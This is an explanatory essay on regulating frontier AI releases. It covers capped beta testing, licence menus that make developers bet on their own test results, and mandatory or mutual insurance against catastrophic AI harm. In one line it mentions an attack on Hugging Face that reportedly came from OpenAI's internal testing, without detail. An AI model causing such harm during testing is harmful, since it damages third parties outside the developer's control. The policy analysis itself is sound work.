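The model has two periods. In the first, the developer can release the product to everyone or only to a limited group, which Guerreiro and colleagues call beta testing. The more people use the product, the more likely the developer is to learn how harmful it is. In the second period, the developer either releases the product to everyone or withdraws it. An unregulated developer releases too widely in both periods, because it collects what users pay and bears little of the harm to everyone else.

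Making the developer pay for the harm afterwards would solve this if everyone agreed about the risk. But suppose users will pay 10 each for the product, and society expects 15 of harm per user while the developer expects only 6. A developer that has to pay for all the harm still expects to keep 4 per user, so it goes ahead, even though society expects a net loss of 5 per user.

The regulator could instead charge 15 per user in advance, based on its own estimate. The developer would then lose money on every sale, whatever it believed about the harm. In the model, such an up-front tax can produce the right decision in the second period.

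The tax doesn't work as well for the test. An optimistic developer expects the test to produce good results and lead to a profitable release, so it wants a larger test than the regulator does. The ideal tax would correct for this by charging more optimistic developers more, so developers will pretend to be pessimistic if the regulator asks what they believe.

When an immediate full release looks too risky, the best number of testers, m, is given in the model by

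m/κ = (α × Λ × N/κ)^(1/(1 − α))

as long as the right side is no greater than 1. Here N is the whole population, and κ is the number of testers that guarantees an informative result. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, determines how the chance of learning something rises with the size of the test. Λ is the expected future benefit of what the test reveals, divided by the present cost of adding one more tester.

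A single tax rate can't suit developers that expect different benefits from a test. Suppose that N is 100 million, κ is 1 million, α is 0.5 and the regulator estimates that Λ is 0.01. By that estimate, the best test has 250,000 users. A developer that expects twice the benefit from the results will test on 1 million. A tax that doubled the cost of adding a tester would bring this developer back to 250,000, but a developer that shared the regulator's view of the benefit would then test on only 62,500.

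Guerreiro and colleagues recommend that the regulator allow full release immediately if the risk looks low enough. Otherwise, it should cap the test, at 250,000 users in this example, and use the results to decide whether the developer may release the product to everyone or must withdraw it. Without a tax, every developer in the model wants to test on at least that many people, because developers ignore most of the harm. The regulator can therefore set one cap for all of them without knowing what any of them believes.

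Guerreiro and colleagues point out that a tax would have the same effect as limits if it confiscated the revenue of any developer that departed from the right numbers. The tax that fails here is one set at a fixed rate per user.

The cap and approval also work when a developer can't pay for all the harm it does. If its payments can't exceed its sales revenue, charging for harm afterwards fails even when everyone agrees about the risk. The recommendation still holds when customers overlook harm to themselves, such as a chatbot weakening their memory. These customers pay more than the product is worth to them, which gives the developer even more reason to release it.

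In the model, a limited test is useful because the developer can withdraw the product later. If the developer can't withdraw it, the regulator should simply allow releases whose expected benefit exceeds the expected harm and forbid the rest. Publishing an AI model's weights is irreversible, although a developer could first test the AI model on a service it controls.

This analysis assumes that the developer and the regulator both see the test results, which limits how far it applies to frontier AI. Real developers often hold the results and can choose testers who are unlikely to find trouble. Under the rule, the regulator doesn't have to rely on the developer to be honest about its beliefs, but it still needs honest evidence.

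In the model, harm also rises with the number of users, so a test with few users does little damage. But a cap on users would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from OpenAI's internal testing.

Finally, Guerreiro and colleagues judge every outcome by the regulator's beliefs. If the developer in the earlier example is right that the harm is 6 per user, blocking the release leaves society worse off by 4 per user. A limited test should reduce such mistakes because it gives a pessimistic regulator a chance to learn that it was wrong.

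Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which restricted access to Claude Mythos in April 2026, as an example of a developer choosing a limited release for itself. But Anthropic could still decide what to do with the results. They see Europe's bans and regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new products, as close to their recommendation. But companies apply to join the sandboxes, while the testing they recommend would be compulsory.

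Liability works well when developers know much more than regulators, mostly agree with them about the risk, and have to pay for the damage they do. These conditions fit the case of a faulty billing chatbot better than that of a model that might help someone make a pathogen.

### Making developers bet on their own tests

A regulator that relies on test results can mistake a bad model for a good one, because bad models sometimes do well on short tests by luck. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) examines when a regulator that can only test models from outside can design rules that attract good models and deter bad ones.

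In their scheme, a company pays an entry fee and chooses a licence from a menu. The licence determines how much the company may earn, up to a cap, based on how its model does in testing. Under the obedience condition, a company whose model breaks the standard can't expect to earn back its fee with any licence. Under the participation condition, which Singh and colleagues call feasibility, every company whose model meets the standard can expect to profit from at least one licence.

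With a fee of $15 million and a cap of $250 million, the simplest licence lets a company earn $250 million if it passes the test and nothing if it fails. Because 6% of $250 million is $15 million, a company with a bad model stays out if its chance of passing is 6% or less, and a company with a good model enters if its chance is more than 6%.

The test has to become stricter as the market becomes more valuable. If a frontier model could earn $10 billion and the fee stayed at $15 million, a bad model's chance of passing would have to be no more than 0.15%. The regulator could also raise the fee, but that would keep out small companies that can't afford it.

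A licence can also work like a series of bets. Suppose the standard is that a model refuses more than 80% of dangerous requests. The company may then earn

fee × [1 + λ(x₁ − 0.8)] × [1 + λ(x₂ − 0.8)] × …

up to the cap, where each x is 1 if the model refuses a test request and 0 if it complies, and λ is the size of the bet, which the company chooses. With λ = 1, each refusal raises the permitted earnings by 20% and each failure cuts them by 80%. Over ten requests, a model that refuses 90% of the time turns the $15 million fee into about $39 million on average. A model that refuses 70% of the time turns it into about $5 million. A company that knows its model is below the standard can't expect to profit from a bet of any size, so it has no reason to enter.

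Singh and colleagues prove that a menu can meet both conditions only if the standard has two properties. Any random mix of two models that break the standard must also break it, and a model exactly on the borderline must count as breaking it. Mathematicians call a set of probabilities with these properties a credal set, so the scheme is called a credal mechanism.

Checklists often violate this requirement. For example, a rule might require a model to refuse more than 80% of dangerous requests in biology and more than 80% in cybersecurity.

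| Model | Refusals in biology | Refusals in cybersecurity | Meets the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 70% | No |
| B | 70% | 100% | No |
| Half the requests to A, half to B, at random | 85% | 85% | Yes |

The mix meets the rule even though every answer comes from a model that breaks it. No menu of licences can admit the mix and keep out both A and B, because the mix's expected earnings from any licence are the average of A's and B's. If the mix's expected earnings exceed the fee, so do those of at least one of the two models.

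The regulator can close this gap by rejecting every mix of failing models, which here means requiring an average above 90% across the two subjects. But this also rejects a single model that actually refuses 85% of requests in each subject, because its results look the same as the mix's. Lowering the required average to 84% would admit that model but also A and B, so the regulator has to choose between rejecting a model that should pass and admitting models that should fail.

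In one experiment, a simulated company combined three forbidden patterns of results. The regulator granted a licence when it compared the combination with each pattern separately. When the regulator also treated combinations of those patterns as forbidden, the company had no reason to enter.

Another experiment used Waterbirds, a collection of photographs in which 95% of the waterbirds in the training data appear against water. The rule was meant to discourage image classifiers from relying on the background. One classifier relied on it heavily, and the researchers had trained another to rely on it less. With a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, the classifier that relied less on the background reached the cap, and the other never earned back its fee. In a third experiment, on fairness between two groups, the researchers found that the scheme could deter companies near the limit because the regulator's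 measure of unfairness was biased.

These experiments used image classifiers and simulated companies, so they don't show how a developer with a release date would behave. The mechanism also assumes a company knows how good its model is. An overconfident company would enter, though it would probably do badly in testing and be allowed to earn little. A cap on earnings has little effect on a developer that gives its model away.

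### When an insurer has reason to look

Insurance can correct for a developer's optimism because the insurer sets the price using its own estimate of the risk. If a developer puts its risk of a $100 million accident at 2% a year and the insurer puts it at 10%, cover will cost at least $10 million a year. The developer then has a reason to pay $5 million for an inspection that lowers the premium by more than that, even if it thinks the inspection is pointless. This works only if insurance is compulsory, because an optimistic developer would otherwise consider the premium a bad deal and go without.

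Insurance also creates moral hazard, a weaker incentive to be careful when somebody else pays for the damage. Suppose $3 million of safeguards would reduce the chance of a $100 million accident from 10% to 1%. An uninsured developer that understood this would buy the safeguards because they would reduce its expected losses by $9 million. A fully insured developer with a fixed premium would save nothing by buying them. If it had to pay the first $40 million of any claim, the safeguards would reduce its expected losses by $3.6 million, so it would buy them.

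In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurers reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it. Besides making clients pay part of each claim, insurers can check how a client behaves, charge careless clients more, require safety measures and refuse to cover anyone who won't adopt them. Some have also paid for safety research or lobbied for stricter rules. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which has a stake in the answer but didn't fund the research.

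An insurer has more reason to investigate when it has more to lose. With $100 million of cover, mistaking a 10% risk for a 1% risk costs an insurer $9 million a year on average, so a $1 million investigation is worthwhile. With $5 million of cover, the same mistake costs $450,000 a year. A law that required developers to buy only a small policy could therefore leave many developers insured without giving insurers much reason to investigate them.

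Insurers can also make lying expensive by refusing to pay a client that broke the terms of its policy. A developer that hid a bad test result could lose its cover just when it needed to make a claim. To avoid leaving victims unpaid, a law could require the insurer to compensate them first and then recover the money from the developer.

An insurer has no financial reason to investigate harm that nobody can trace, because it pays only for harm that the developer is liable for. Trout reports cases in which insurers encouraged clients to avoid liability by complying superficially or hiding information. He finds that insurance works best alongside laws that assign liability to one party or make that party pay regardless of fault, because these laws leave less to dispute in court.

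Competition can also lead insurers to charge too little. If the chance of an accident is 1% a year, there is a 90% chance that ten years will pass without one. An insurer that charged half the proper premium would probably look successful throughout that time, while its more careful rivals lost customers.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under proposals such as the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. It recommends compulsory liability insurance instead of licensed verifiers because insurers would have their own capital at stake. That is an advantage over a verifier that earns the same fee whether or not an accident follows. But the case for insurers is weaker if developers can choose their insurer, because they can still look for the one that asks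 the fewest questions.

### Losses that nobody can pay for

According to Trout, insurance could improve safety most where a catastrophe would hurt people other than the developer's customers. Customers put little pressure on developers to prevent such events, and people are especially bad at judging rare disasters. But insurance policies typically exclude these losses. Guerreiro and colleagues mention that major insurers have tried to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies altogether.

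Trout therefore suggests a law requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophic risks, preferably through a single specialised mutual (an insurer owned by its customers). The law would bar pure captives, which are insurers that a company sets up to cover only itself, because they would leave the risk with the developer.

If four developers own such a mutual equally and one causes $2 billion of damage, each pays $500 million, including the three that had nothing to do with the accident. The developers would therefore want the mutual to inspect every member thoroughly, and a developer that disliked the inspection would have no other insurer to go to. They might still resist giving the mutual sensitive information if they feared it would reach their rivals.

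Like a developer, a mutual can be judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay all the damages it might owe. Suppose a mutual can pay $10 billion and there is a 1% chance of a disaster that does $500 billion of damage. The expected harm is $5 billion, of which the mutual bears $100 million. A $1 billion safeguard that halved the chance of disaster would reduce the expected harm to society by $2.5 billion but save the mutual only $50 million, so its members would have no financial reason to require it.

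The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that insurance, bonds and capital requirements all assume that a company can pay for harm afterwards. Nobody can pay for an existential catastrophe, so the article concludes that only licensing, independent testing and the power to halt an activity will work. But an insurer with $10 billion at stake still has reason to look for faults, such as broken monitoring, that could lead to small accidents as well as large ones. Insurance can therefore help prevent some catastrophes even though it could never pay for them.

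A regulator has to address the rest of the risk before the harm occurs. It could charge the developer the full $5 billion of expected harm, but then it would have to defend a precise figure for something that has never happened. To approve or block a release, it only has to judge whether the expected harm is larger than the expected benefit. It could also ask for the insurer's inspection report before deciding. The insurer could lose up to $10 billion if it missed a serious fault, so it has a reason to be careful that a hired evaluator lacks. However, it would earn its premium only if the release went ahead.
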